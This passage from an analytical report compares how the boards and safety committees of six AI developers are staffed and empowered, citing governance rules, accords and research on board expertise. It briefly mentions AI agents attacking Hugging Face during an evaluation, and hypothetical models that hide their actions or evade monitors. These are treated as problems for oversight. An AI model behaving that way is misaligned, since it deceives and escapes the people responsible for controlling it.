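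A stricter test of independence changes the result in the other direction. Not For Private Gain, the coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, treats five of the eight independent voters at OpenAI Group as having commercial ties to the company or its market. Leaving them out would reduce the share of independent voters with some machine-learning experience to 8 of 46, or 17%, with none at OpenAI. Fontaine, the one independent voter with AI safety experience, is at Anthropic and would be unaffected.

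## Do the directors with relevant expertise sit on the committees that oversee safety?

At OpenAI, all three of the Foundation's directors with direct experience in machine learning, AI safety or security sit on its Safety and Security Committee. At Anthropic, neither of the safety and risk committee's two members has any experience in those fields. The other four companies do not appear to have a committee devoted to AI safety, so safety oversight falls to committees with other duties or to the whole board.

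A board committee is a small group of directors who study a subject in more depth than the full board can. Its charter, which the board approves, sets out what it must review and what it may decide alone. Most committees question managers, read their reports and make recommendations to the other directors. A few can act on their own. For example, an audit committee can dismiss the company's outside accountants.

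| Company | Committee closest to AI safety | Its subject | Power over a model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | Safety and security across all of OpenAI | Can halt it |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | AI safety and other risks | No known power to halt it |
| Alphabet | Audit and compliance committee | Accounts, compliance and the company's major risks | Reviews risks and reports to the board |
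| Microsoft | Environmental, social and public policy committee | Responsible AI, among other policy subjects; the audit committee covers cybersecurity | Reviews policy and advises the board |
| Meta | Audit and risk oversight committee; privacy committee | Accounts and major risks; privacy | Reviews risks and reports to the board |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Probably the audit committee | Accounts and financial controls | No known power to halt it |

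### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI set up its safety committee in May 2024 under four directors: Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. None of them had researched machine learning or AI safety. Five of OpenAI's technical and policy experts, including several machine-learning researchers, also sat on the committee, but they worked for Altman, who was helping to oversee his own decisions. In August, OpenAI recruited Zico Kolter to its board for his expertise in "AI safety and alignment", according to OpenAI (2024), and put him on the committee at once. Altman left the committee in September and Kolter became its chair, alongside D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone. Until then the committee could only make recommendations. It then gained the authority to supervise the safety evaluations of new models and to delay their launch, Fortune (2024) reported.

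OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general made these powers more secure. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. A threshold covers only the dangers that someone thought to measure, so the committee could still stop a model that passed every test if its testers had noticed something odd.

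Kolter said the agreement largely confirmed the authority his committee already had, according to Fortune (2025). He was probably right about the list of powers, but OpenAI had granted those powers itself and could have taken them back. It would now have to answer to the attorney general if it did.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee does not approve each model, so it has to hear about a problem early enough to intervene. The agreement helps by giving Kolter "full observation rights" at the meetings of OpenAI Group's board and access to the information it receives about safety decisions.

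The committee's power to change procedures may matter more than its power over releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal evaluation, so the committee had no release to delay. It could have required OpenAI to run its monitoring during evaluations as well. It is unclear whether the committee has since done so.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September. If none of the earlier members has left, its five members are Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The table below compares them with the Foundation's other directors and does the same for Anthropic. Each pair in the table gives direct experience first, then adjacent experience.

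| Group | Members | Machine learning | AI safety | Security | Policy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, committee | 5 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 3 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 1 |
| OpenAI, rest of the Foundation's board | 6 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 3 | 5 / 1 |
| Anthropic, committee | 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 0 |
| Anthropic, rest of the board | 4 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 4 / 0 |

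OpenAI seems to have deliberately chosen the committee's members for their relevant experience. All four of the Foundation's directors with any security experience are on it, but only two of the seven with direct business experience are. Those two are Seligman, who managed the consequences of a serious hack, and D'Angelo, who runs a company that builds on AI models.

The specialists also have more influence on this committee than anywhere else at OpenAI. If it decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need one more vote to halt a release, whereas they would need four more on the Foundation's full board. But the other three members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, also vote on OpenAI Group's board, so the two researchers cannot halt a release without persuading someone who also has duties to the company.

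Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that shared directors would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the agreement protected the charity better than earlier proposals, which would have left it mostly handing out grants. She added that outsiders struggle to judge how well such companies are governed because they have to publish so little. The committee's expertise is hard to judge for the same reason, since outsiders can see its members' careers but not its minutes.

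### Anthropic's committee

Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, so the committee can't have had its current membership for long. A Reuters article that KSL carried in late October named no other members, and Anthropic does not seem to have announced any by early December.

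Narasimhan has run clinical trials, and Liddell has run the finances of two very large companies. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reports that he played a key role in taking General Motors public. Both men are used to making decisions in which an error could cost a company billions of dollars and, in Narasimhan's case, harm patients.

The committee's lack of technical knowledge comes from the choice of directors, because Anthropic could not have formed a much more technical committee from the board it had. An independent committee had to come from four directors, and the only one with any machine-learning experience was Reed Hastings, at the adjacent level. Adding him would have changed the committee's machine-learning entry from "0 / 0" to "0 / 1". Dario Amodei knows far more, but a committee that included him would be overseeing its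 own member.

The committee's powers are also less clear than those of OpenAI's committee. Stokel-Walker reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, had not seen any explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for increasingly capable models, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made that decision, but they had to send the board and the Trust the evidence before going ahead. Directors could then object, but a release did not require their consent.

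Anthropic has a second group of overseers, the Trust, which advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The Trust adds little to the committee's technical knowledge. None of the trustees Anthropic has named has any experience in machine learning, and only Richard Fontaine has any in AI safety, at the adjacent level.

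Recent changes may also have weakened the Trust's hold on the board. According to DT Next's *Corporate experiment*, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said a committee controlled by the founders can help overrule one of the Trust's four board appointments. He called the Trust's authority "watered down", though he did not think the changes fundamentally altered the company's governance. If the founders blocked one appointment, the Trust would be sure of only three of the seven seats. The Trust chose both members of the safety committee, so a dispute over its appointments could also affect who can serve on it.

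### How the two committees would handle the same problem

Suppose testers find, a week before a launch, that a new model sometimes hides what it has done. Engineers retrain it, the behaviour disappears from the tests, and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

At OpenAI, Kolter could ask whether the testers had used new situations or only reused old ones, which the model might have learned to recognise. Christiano has spent years studying whether training removes bad behaviour or conceals it. If they were dissatisfied and one other member agreed, the committee could halt the release.

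They would have less control over what happened next, because OpenAI Group's board sets the budget for safety research, and only the other three committee members can vote on that board. If management understaffed the monitoring team, the committee could demand better monitoring several times a year but could not change the budget.

At Anthropic, Narasimhan and Liddell would probably ask good questions about the process. Narasimhan knows that a drug team should decide before a trial what result would count as a failure, and he could ask whether the testers had done the same. Liddell could ask who would lose money from a delay, and whether any of those people had written the report. Neither could tell from the results whether the model still hid its actions, so they would need an expert they trusted.

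If they concluded that the release should wait, they could bring the dispute to the full board and vote on it there. The board also controls the budget and can dismiss Amodei. They might not win, because the vacant seat leaves the Trust's directors and the others with three votes each. If Amodei still had his tie-breaking vote, the committee would need Yasmin Razavi's support or a new Trust-appointed director.

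OpenAI's arrangement suits a sudden technical dispute about one model, because the people who can understand the evidence can also act on it. Anthropic's suits a slower problem, such as a company that still meets its safety rules but spends less and less on enforcing them, because executives on the main board would see the budgets and could argue about them before a crisis.

Committee size also matters. OpenAI's committee has five members and could lose one and still have a safety specialist. Anthropic's has only two, who must agree to decide anything. One of those two, Narasimhan, also runs Novartis, which operates in about 120 countries, according to Financial Express, so he might be unavailable if both companies had a crisis in the same week.

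If Anthropic gave its empty board seat to a safety researcher and put that person on this committee, the committee would have a voting member with expertise in AI safety.

### When AI falls to an audit committee

An audit committee oversees a company's accounts, its internal controls and its outside accountants. Many boards have also made it responsible for any large risk that no other committee covers, including cyberattacks, privacy and now AI.

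Nasdaq requires an audit committee to have at least three members, all independent. Each must be able to read a balance sheet when appointed, and at least one needs a background in finance or accounting. Controlled companies get no permanent exemption. Members also may not accept any consulting fee from the company, so a $50,000 contract would disqualify the professor on the invented board in the second section, even though the ordinary independence test would allow it. These rules make sense for financial oversight, but together they exclude some of the researchers best able to evaluate a model.

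The committee also has little spare time. Suppose it meets eight times a year for three hours, or 24 hours a year. It must go through the company's results each quarter before publication, and once a year it reviews the full accounts and the auditors' work. If it spends a tenth of its time on AI, that is 2.4 hours a year, or 12 minutes per model at a company that releases 12 models a year.

Audit committees already have practices that a new safety committee would need to learn. They meet outside accountants without managers present and track problems until someone fixes them. US law also requires them to set up a confidential channel for employees to report concerns about the accounts. A company could easily extend that channel to concerns about AI models.

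Alphabet's audit and compliance committee has included Martín Chávez, who has related experience in machine learning and security, and Roger Ferguson, a former central banker. Their backgrounds suit safety oversight better than those on most audit committees. The company's two most distinguished outside scientists, John Hennessy and Frances Arnold, have instead served on the committee that nominates directors. In 2024 Trillium Asset Management, an investment firm, asked shareholders to add AI to the audit committee's charter. Alphabet's directors opposed the proposal and it failed. The change would have obliged the committee to put AI on its agenda, but would not have added any expertise.

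Microsoft has assigned oversight of responsible AI to a policy committee that Penny Pritzker, a former commerce secretary, has chaired. This suits questions about regulation or public trust and avoids adding to the audit committee's workload, but it separates AI from cybersecurity, which the audit committee oversees. A stolen model or an AI agent that broke into a network would concern both committees, and neither would have a member who had worked in security.

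None of these four companies has an independent director who specializes in AI safety, so no committee made up of independent directors could include one. The next table lists every independent director with any relevant experience, all of it at the adjacent level.

| Company | Machine learning | AI safety | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Hennessy, Arnold, Chávez | Nobody | Chávez |
| Microsoft | Reid Hoffman until 8 December, then probably John Collison | Nobody | Nobody |
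| Meta | Patrick Collison, Andrew Houston, Tony Xu | Nobody | Nobody |
| SpaceX | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The result for SpaceX is the same whichever committees its five independent directors sit on, because none of them could judge the technical content of a report on Grok for themselves. Roelof Botha, whom SpaceX chose partly for his knowledge of audit committees, could make sure that such a report reached the board on time.

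### Meta's privacy committee as a precedent

A US regulator has already imposed a board committee on Meta. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. The settlement required an independent privacy committee on the board and took some decisions away from Mark Zuckerberg. Only the committee can remove the officers who run the privacy programme, and an outside assessor reports to it every quarter. According to the FTC, removing a committee member takes a supermajority of the board.

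A similar committee for AI could let Meta's safety staff report bad news without being fired by the executives whose products they delay. Zuckerberg could still release a model without the committee's approval.

The record since then is mixed. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had not fully complied with the order and that the assessor had found gaps in its privacy programme. Meta disputed this. The committee did not prevent the alleged failures, although the reporting it oversaw may have helped the FTC find them. Nancy Killefer and Robert Kimmitt, who have both served on the committee, know government well. Because privacy rules are mostly law, that knowledge qualifies them reasonably well for this committee, but less well for judging an AI model.

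### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Microsoft did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarised the accord's subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Each signatory agreed to designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee its controls, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The committee would receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from internal and external evaluators, and make sure the company fixed any problems they found.

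To fulfil that last duty, a committee needs some way to insist on a repair, but the clause gives it no specific power to do so, such as the power to delay a release. The clause also does not define "independent" or require any member to know about AI. A company could comply by handing the new reports to its existing audit committee, whose members would have even less time for them.

The accord has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. A committee at xAI and one at Google could therefore receive reports based on different tests and definitions of a serious problem. A director without technical training would struggle to tell which report was more reassuring. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and the text leaves open turning its commitments into law.

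OpenAI's committee already meets the accord's description, if a committee of the Foundation's board counts. Christiano joined the committee before the signing, so the accord does not explain the improvement in its expertise. Anthropic's committee appeared in its October prospectus, four weeks after the signing, but the company could have formed it earlier. SpaceX faces the largest change, because its board has no known AI committee and xAI's signature commits it to having one.

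It is unclear whether any signatory has changed a committee because of the accord. A listed company normally has to announce a new director's committee seats, but not an existing director's move to another committee. Alphabet and Meta usually publish their proxy statements in April, so their shareholders may have to wait until spring 2027 to learn who has the job.

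## What determines who is chosen for these boards?

Listed companies must have some directors who can read financial statements, but no current law or exchange rule seems to require one who understands AI. Founders, investors, trustees and existing directors fill the remaining seats largely as they like. Conflicts of interest rule out many of the few people who have worked on AI safety.

### Stock exchange and disclosure rules

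The only knowledge that listed companies must require of directors is financial, and the rule applies only to audit committee members. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require three independent members on the committee, according to the law firm Cooley (2024). Nasdaq also bars anyone who helped prepare the company's accounts in the past three years. Nasdaq expects members to be able to read financial statements when they join, as Deloitte's *Audit committee requirements* notes, while the New York exchange gives new members a reasonable time to learn.

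Newly listed companies get extra time to fill their audit committees with qualified members. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, one member must qualify by the first day of trading, a majority within 90 days and the whole committee within a year. SpaceX's appointment of Roelof Botha fits this timetable. It appointed him within about two weeks of its listing, partly for his audit committee experience.

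These rules explain only part of the preference for business careers. The five listed companies together need at least 15 audit committee members, but they have 37 independent directors with direct business experience. Those 15 do not have to be accountants, because Nasdaq accepts a former chief executive as the member with a financial background. Reed Hastings, who ran Netflix, would probably qualify at Anthropic.

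Stock exchange rules require a listed company to have three directors who can understand a cash flow statement. No exchange has a similar rule for AI, so even a company that earns its money from AI models does not need a director who can understand a safety evaluation.

The SEC came closest to asking about technical knowledge with its abandoned proposal on directors' cybersecurity expertise. The proposal would not have required a company to have a director with this expertise, but would have made it easier to see when a company had none. The final rule from the SEC (2023) passed without it, by three votes to two along party lines, according to Cooley. The agency's reason, quoted in IR Magazine, was that "effective cyber-security processes are designed and administered largely at the management level". According to JD Supra, the SEC also thought investors could decide well enough from the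 other information the rule requires. Companies must still describe how their boards oversee cyber risk and what expertise the responsible managers have.

The SEC's argument could also apply to AI, because managers design and run the safety tests. But managers also prepare the accounts, and after executives at Enron and WorldCom hid frauds from their boards, Congress still wanted to know whether audit committees had a financial expert. An expert director is most useful when managers have a reason to present the evidence favourably, such as wanting to meet a launch date.

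Without a rule requiring it, companies disclose little about this kind of expertise. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported that only a third of 25 top companies highlighted cybersecurity expertise in a director's biography, and only a handful of those explained how the director had acquired it.

### Preparing to sell shares

OpenAI and Anthropic both appointed finance executives while they were preparing to sell shares to the public.

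| Date | Finance appointment | Stage of the company's offering |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi, OpenAI | No known filing |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell, Anthropic | About four months before the confidential draft filing, and nine before trading began |
| 21 July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince, OpenAI | Probably after a confidential filing, with no listing planned before 2027 |

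MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* reported Anthropic's confidential draft IPO filing in June 2026. PitchBook's second-quarter analyst note, *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), stated that OpenAI had filed one too. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz wrote in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI was not planning to list before 2027.

Given the dates, the offerings probably influenced these choices. Liddell had helped take General Motors public, and a company about to sell shares would value that experience. But Anthropic (2026) attributed his appointment to his 30 years of senior leadership at large, complex organisations, which would be useful to an AI company whether or not it sold shares.

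Companies also appoint finance executives when they are not preparing a public offering. Microsoft has been public since 1986, and two of the last three directors it chose, John David Rainey and Carmine Di Sibio, came from finance and accounting. OpenAI had another reason to want such people, because its October 2025 agreement with California requires it to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors.

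The timing also doesn't show that bankers took seats that would otherwise have gone to safety researchers. Anthropic still had an empty board seat when it went public. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano seven weeks after the two bankers, though without a vote on the company's board. Both companies could have appointed a finance executive and a voting safety researcher, so the offerings help explain the finance appointments but not the absence of a voting safety researcher.

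### Conflicts of interest

Most people who have worked on AI safety full-time have done so at an AI developer, at a grant-funded nonprofit or in government. Each of these careers can create a conflict of interest that a retired chief financial officer would not have.

Former employees of AI developers often keep their shares. Anthropic's trustees must have no financial interest in the company, so a safety researcher who left Anthropic with stock would have to give it up before joining the Trust. A researcher who still held OpenAI shares would gain when Anthropic fell behind.

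Grants are a less obvious problem. Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while working at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had been an early investor in Anthropic. AI developers also fund outside research directly. In December 2023 OpenAI, in partnership with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, announced $10 million in grants for work on controlling very capable AI systems.

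Nasdaq's limit on payments between a company and a director's own organisation is 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is higher. This is stricter for a small research organisation than for a large customer. For example, an AI developer with revenue of $20 billion might consider two candidates. One runs a safety nonprofit with a budget of $3 million. Since 5% of that is only $150,000, the $200,000 limit applies, and a $250,000 grant from the developer would disqualify her. The other runs a bank that buys the developer's models. Here the developer is the recipient, and 5% of its revenue is $1 billion, so the bank could spend $900 million a year on the models and its chief executive would still pass this part of the test.

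The rule measures how much a payment matters to its recipient, which is reasonable, since a small nonprofit's survival could depend on $250,000. But it makes the banker easier to appoint as an independent director than the researcher, even though the banker's business with the company is 3,600 times as large.

Government posts create the firmest limits. Federal criminal law bars officials without a waiver from taking part in government matters that affect the finances of an organisation on whose board they sit. Christiano's promise to stay out of all OpenAI matters at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation therefore went little further than the law, but he also promised to stay out of all model evaluations, which went well beyond it.

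The law mostly bars people who run rival AI companies from these boards. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust statute, forbids anyone from being a director or officer of two competing corporations if both are above a modest size. Congress worried that a shared director could help rivals coordinate prices or plans, and the ban applies even without proof that this happened. There are exceptions where the competing sales are small.

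Google and Apple ran into this rule in 2009. Schmidt had joined Apple's board in 2006 while he was Google's chief executive. Google then launched the Android phone system and the Chrome browser, which competed with Apple's products, and the Federal Trade Commission began to investigate. Schmidt left Apple's board in August 2009. Arthur Levinson, who sat on both boards, left Google's board that October.

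The same statute may be relevant to Donald Harrison, the Google executive who resigned from SpaceX's board in November 2026. When a change in a company's business makes an existing director ineligible, the law allows a year to comply. SpaceX acquired xAI, which competes directly with Google's Gemini, on 2 February 2026. If Harrison's job made him an officer in the legal sense, he would have had to leave one of the two companies by early February 2027. Neither SpaceX nor Musk mentioned the statute when Harrison resigned, so it is unclear whether it was the reason.

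Section 8 does not cover professors, retired researchers or the staff of most nonprofits. About 100 experts, many of them academics, contributed to the first *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. Some would refuse a board seat, because a director must keep the company's secrets and could no longer criticise it freely. Still, each of the six companies would need only one willing expert. Conflicts make the search harder, but they don't adequately explain why five of the companies have no independent safety researcher on their boards.

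### What the choosers have to look for

The people who fill these seats work from texts that cover independence in detail and expertise hardly at all.

| Text | Who chooses | What it asks of the people chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq's audit committee rules | The board | Independence, and the ability to read accounts |
| Anthropic's registration statement, on trustees | The trustees | No financial interest; expertise in four fields, including AI safety, is intended |
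| Anthropic's registration statement, on directors | The Trust and the stockholders | No field of expertise in its opening description |
| California's agreement with OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | An independent majority on the company's board; a safety chair who is not on it |
| Delaware's conditions for OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation's board | At least two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board |

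Founders have the most freedom to choose directors. Zuckerberg and Musk can elect whomever they like to most of the seats at Meta and SpaceX, provided enough directors qualify for the audit committee, and both have mainly picked founders and investors. Neither has publicly explained why he has not added an AI researcher. One plausible reason is that each already employs AI researchers and sees the board as a source of business advice.

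Investors usually take a board seat to protect their money. According to loops, Anthropic's charter in force in October gave investors some protection against dilution if the company issued certain new shares without the approval of Yasmin Razavi, the director they had elected. An earlier version required the consent of either Razavi or 61% of the directors for some major decisions. Investors would want a director in that role who understands share terms, as Razavi does.

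Among the bodies that choose directors, only Anthropic's Trust has a text that mentions AI safety expertise, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes that expertise only as something the trustees are intended to have as a group. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect each other, so a trustee whose views were unwelcome would need the others' support every year to stay.

Anthropic has explained the Trust's recent choices mostly in terms of scale and public standing. Daniela Amodei praised Vas Narasimhan for bringing medicines to patients "in one of the most regulated industries", and Anthropic also noted that he believes AI could do the most good in healthcare and life sciences. These are good qualities in a director, and they also match a field in which Anthropic hopes to sell its models. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became a trustee, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, described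 its needs in terms of geopolitical competition over AI, according to Anthropic.

The Trust may also fully control only three of its four seats. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary of press coverage, reports that the Trust elects three directors alone but can only nominate the fourth. The board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent before that person can join or leave. This is consistent with Jesse Fried's remark that the founders can help overrule one appointment. If the empty seat is the fourth one, the Trust would need the committee's consent to give it to a safety researcher.

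OpenAI's written requirements for directors are the most detailed, because two state attorneys general negotiated them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or have any relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. This test is broader than Nasdaq's, but the company's own board decides who passes it. The audit, compensation and nominating committees must consist only of independent directors.

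Neither state asked for any knowledge of AI. The California memorandum names Zico Kolter as the first chair of the Safety and Security Committee but does not describe his qualifications. If he left, the Foundation could replace him with any of its directors who was not on the company's board. The annual training for directors on both boards covers only their legal duties.

Whether the board has expertise like Kolter's and Christiano's therefore depends on OpenAI's choice. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain urged OpenAI to fill the second Foundation-only seat with someone whose expertise was relevant to safety and security as well as philanthropy. The OpenAI Foundation did so and presented the appointment as building on its commitments to the two states.

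The two states worded this commitment differently. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that within a year the Foundation must have at least two directors who do not serve on the company's board. Christiano and Kolter clearly satisfy that. California's version says that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the committee's chair, will serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano was not a director when the parties signed in October 2025, so a strict reader could conclude that someone who already sat on both boards should have given up the company seat.

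"Current" could also mean whoever is a director when the deadline arrives, and neither attorney general seems to have objected in public. The difference affects the balance of expertise because, under the strict reading, one of the company's directors would have had to give up a seat on its board, which a machine-learning researcher could have filled.

### Laws on what a board must know

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating how boards oversee AI safety. The Commission published the voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

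Under that chapter, signatories should make someone responsible for overseeing severe risks, such as a committee of the board or another suitable independent body. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A board with no AI specialist could meet this standard by setting up a committee and arranging regular briefings, because the code doesn't specify what the committee's members must already know.

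California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the internal governance that will put it into practice, and penalises them for breaking their own framework. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code.

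SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees who work on these risks a way to report dangers anonymously. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director at any of these developers could receive an engineer's warning that a model was evading its monitors, but the law does not require anyone on the board to be able to understand it. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties from January 2027, does not appear to set qualifications for directors either.

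Lawmakers have set such qualifications in other fields. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required the risk committee of a large American bank to include at least one expert with experience managing risk at large, complex firms. The rule covers BNY and Wells Fargo. BNY's chief executive, Vince, sits on OpenAI's board, and Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charles Scharf, sits on Microsoft's. Neither board is subject to a similar rule for AI.

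The EU's 2022 NIS2 directive requires member states to mandate cybersecurity training for the people who run important companies, including cloud providers, search engines and social networks. The duty probably falls on the European subsidiaries of Google, Microsoft and Meta, not on the parent companies' boards in the United States. But the directive is an example of how a law can require directors to learn about a technical risk without requiring a company to recruit a specialist.

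The companies could also set their own requirement, such as a bylaw reserving one board seat for someone who has researched AI safety. Delaware law allows a corporation's charter or bylaws to set qualifications for directors, and Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, and Washington, where Microsoft is, have similar provisions. None of the six companies is known to have adopted such a bylaw, and a controlling founder might be reluctant to limit his own choice of directors.

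## Do gaps in board expertise matter, and can advisers or outside assessors fill them?

Directors' expertise seems to affect how much risk a company takes, but research on banks suggests that some kinds of expertise increase that risk. Advisers and outside assessors can supply much of the knowledge a board lacks, but a board with no expert of its own will struggle to choose them well and to know whom to believe when they disagree with management.

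Nobody appears to have tested whether AI developers with more expert directors have fewer accidents, and a test of only six companies would show little. The closest evidence comes from banks around the 2008 financial crisis and from companies hit by cyberattacks.

### Experts on bank boards

After the financial crisis, many reformers blamed bank directors' ignorance of finance. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010) tested this in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, using data on US financial institutions with more than $1 billion in assets. Their sample had between 193 and 322 institutions in each year from 2003 to 2008. They counted independent directors as financial experts if they worked in finance, taught a subject such as accounting or economics, or invested professionally. About a quarter qualified.

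The results contradicted the reformers' view. Bank shares fell by an average of 40% in 2007 and 2008, and by about five percentage points more at banks where the proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a bank and the average). When the researchers also accounted for banks' funding and property lending, the link disappeared in the full sample but remained among the larger banks. At those banks, one more expert among every ten independent directors was associated with returns about four to five percentage points lower.

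Large banks with more experts had also entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses. Minton and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that these experts understood the incentives to take risks. Shareholders keep the profits from a risky bet, while the government may cover part of the loss, so a director who serves shareholders has a reason to favour the bet. Boards with more independent directors were associated with lower risk.

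Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the staff meant to restrain such bets. They scored 72 large US banks on six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer, such as whether the bank had one and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with a finance background and whether it met more often than other banks' committees.

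The measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher had tail risk between 5.4% and 13.2% lower. This is a modest but useful difference, which would reduce the average loss on those days from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%.

The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Minton and colleagues counted people who knew how banks make money, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured the standing of the person whose job was to limit losses. In an AI company, a machine-learning researcher is closer to the first group and an AI safety researcher to the second. A board that recruited only machine-learning researchers might become more comfortable with risk, as Sergey Brin's memo urging Google's engineers to work faster suggests.

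Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with more directors who had long experience in finance had weaker risk departments, perhaps because the banks treated one as a substitute for the other. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by appointing a famous safety researcher to its board and then letting its safety team shrink.

### Experts on cybersecurity

The evidence on cybersecurity is more favourable to experts. *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise* (Li, Krause and Withers, 2026) studied Fortune 500 companies from 2009 to 2018. It found that a chief executive with IT experience, and a board whose directors also sat on technology companies' boards, reduced the chance of a breach more at larger companies than at smaller ones. Each also strengthened the other's effect. All six AI developers, or their parents, are very large, so the result is encouraging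 for them. The career rule gives no credit for most outside board seats, so it may overlook some experience that helps.

Breaches are an awkward measure, though, because companies know only about those they detect. A director who persuades managers to look harder for them could raise the recorded number while making the company safer.

For *Inexpert Supervision*, Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026) interviewed 20 directors, five of whom had cybersecurity expertise, and 18 executives and consultants who report to boards on cybersecurity. They concluded that directors without expertise often tried hard, but their oversight was mostly symbolic, even when they did the same things as the experts.

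Many of these directors asked general questions such as "How are we doing?" or reacted to attacks in the news. Some needed the company's security chief to teach them the subject, tell them what a good programme looked like and decide what they should see. One security chief gave the board a list of questions to ask. These directors were letting the security chief decide how the board would supervise his or her work.

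Lowry and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether expertise substantially affected the quality of directors' questions. All five expert directors said it did, as did 12 of the 13 executives and consultants with recorded views, but eight of 13 non-expert directors said it did not.

Expert directors have an interest in saying that boards need experts, and the interviews measured opinions, not breaches. But the security executives' agreement counts for more, because they would have to answer the harder questions. A survey of company directors also suggests that boards rarely notice such a gap. In the *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* by NACD, an American directors' association, about 75% of 160 respondents agreed that their board understood cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, and only 27% thought it would benefit from recruiting an expert. Yet *The Gap Between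 Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that fewer than 15% of 1,000 randomly chosen US public companies disclosed having a director with cybersecurity experience.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Companies choose their directors, so researchers cannot compare boards as they would compare groups in a randomized trial. A bank that already planned to take more risk might have recruited financiers who understood the plan. Minton and colleagues tested for a narrower version of this problem, in which powerful chief executives pick experts who will approve anything, and found no evidence of it. They still warned that their results do not prove that experts caused the losses.

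The same difficulty affects the research on risk departments, since a cautious bank may both hire a strong risk officer and make safer loans. Ellul and Yerramilli investigated this by studying banks after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The banks that had suffered most did not strengthen their risk departments more than others did in the following years, and their departments remained weaker. This suggests that a company's attitude to risk is hard to change and shapes both its staff and its losses. Further tests suggested that changing attitudes could not account for the whole link between stronger risk departments and lower risk.

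OpenAI shows how selection could mislead someone counting experts at AI companies. Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two months after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, so a comparison made in December would find the most safety expertise at a company that had just had a serious incident. His appointment could not have caused the incident, but someone who looked only at the year's totals could conclude that it did.

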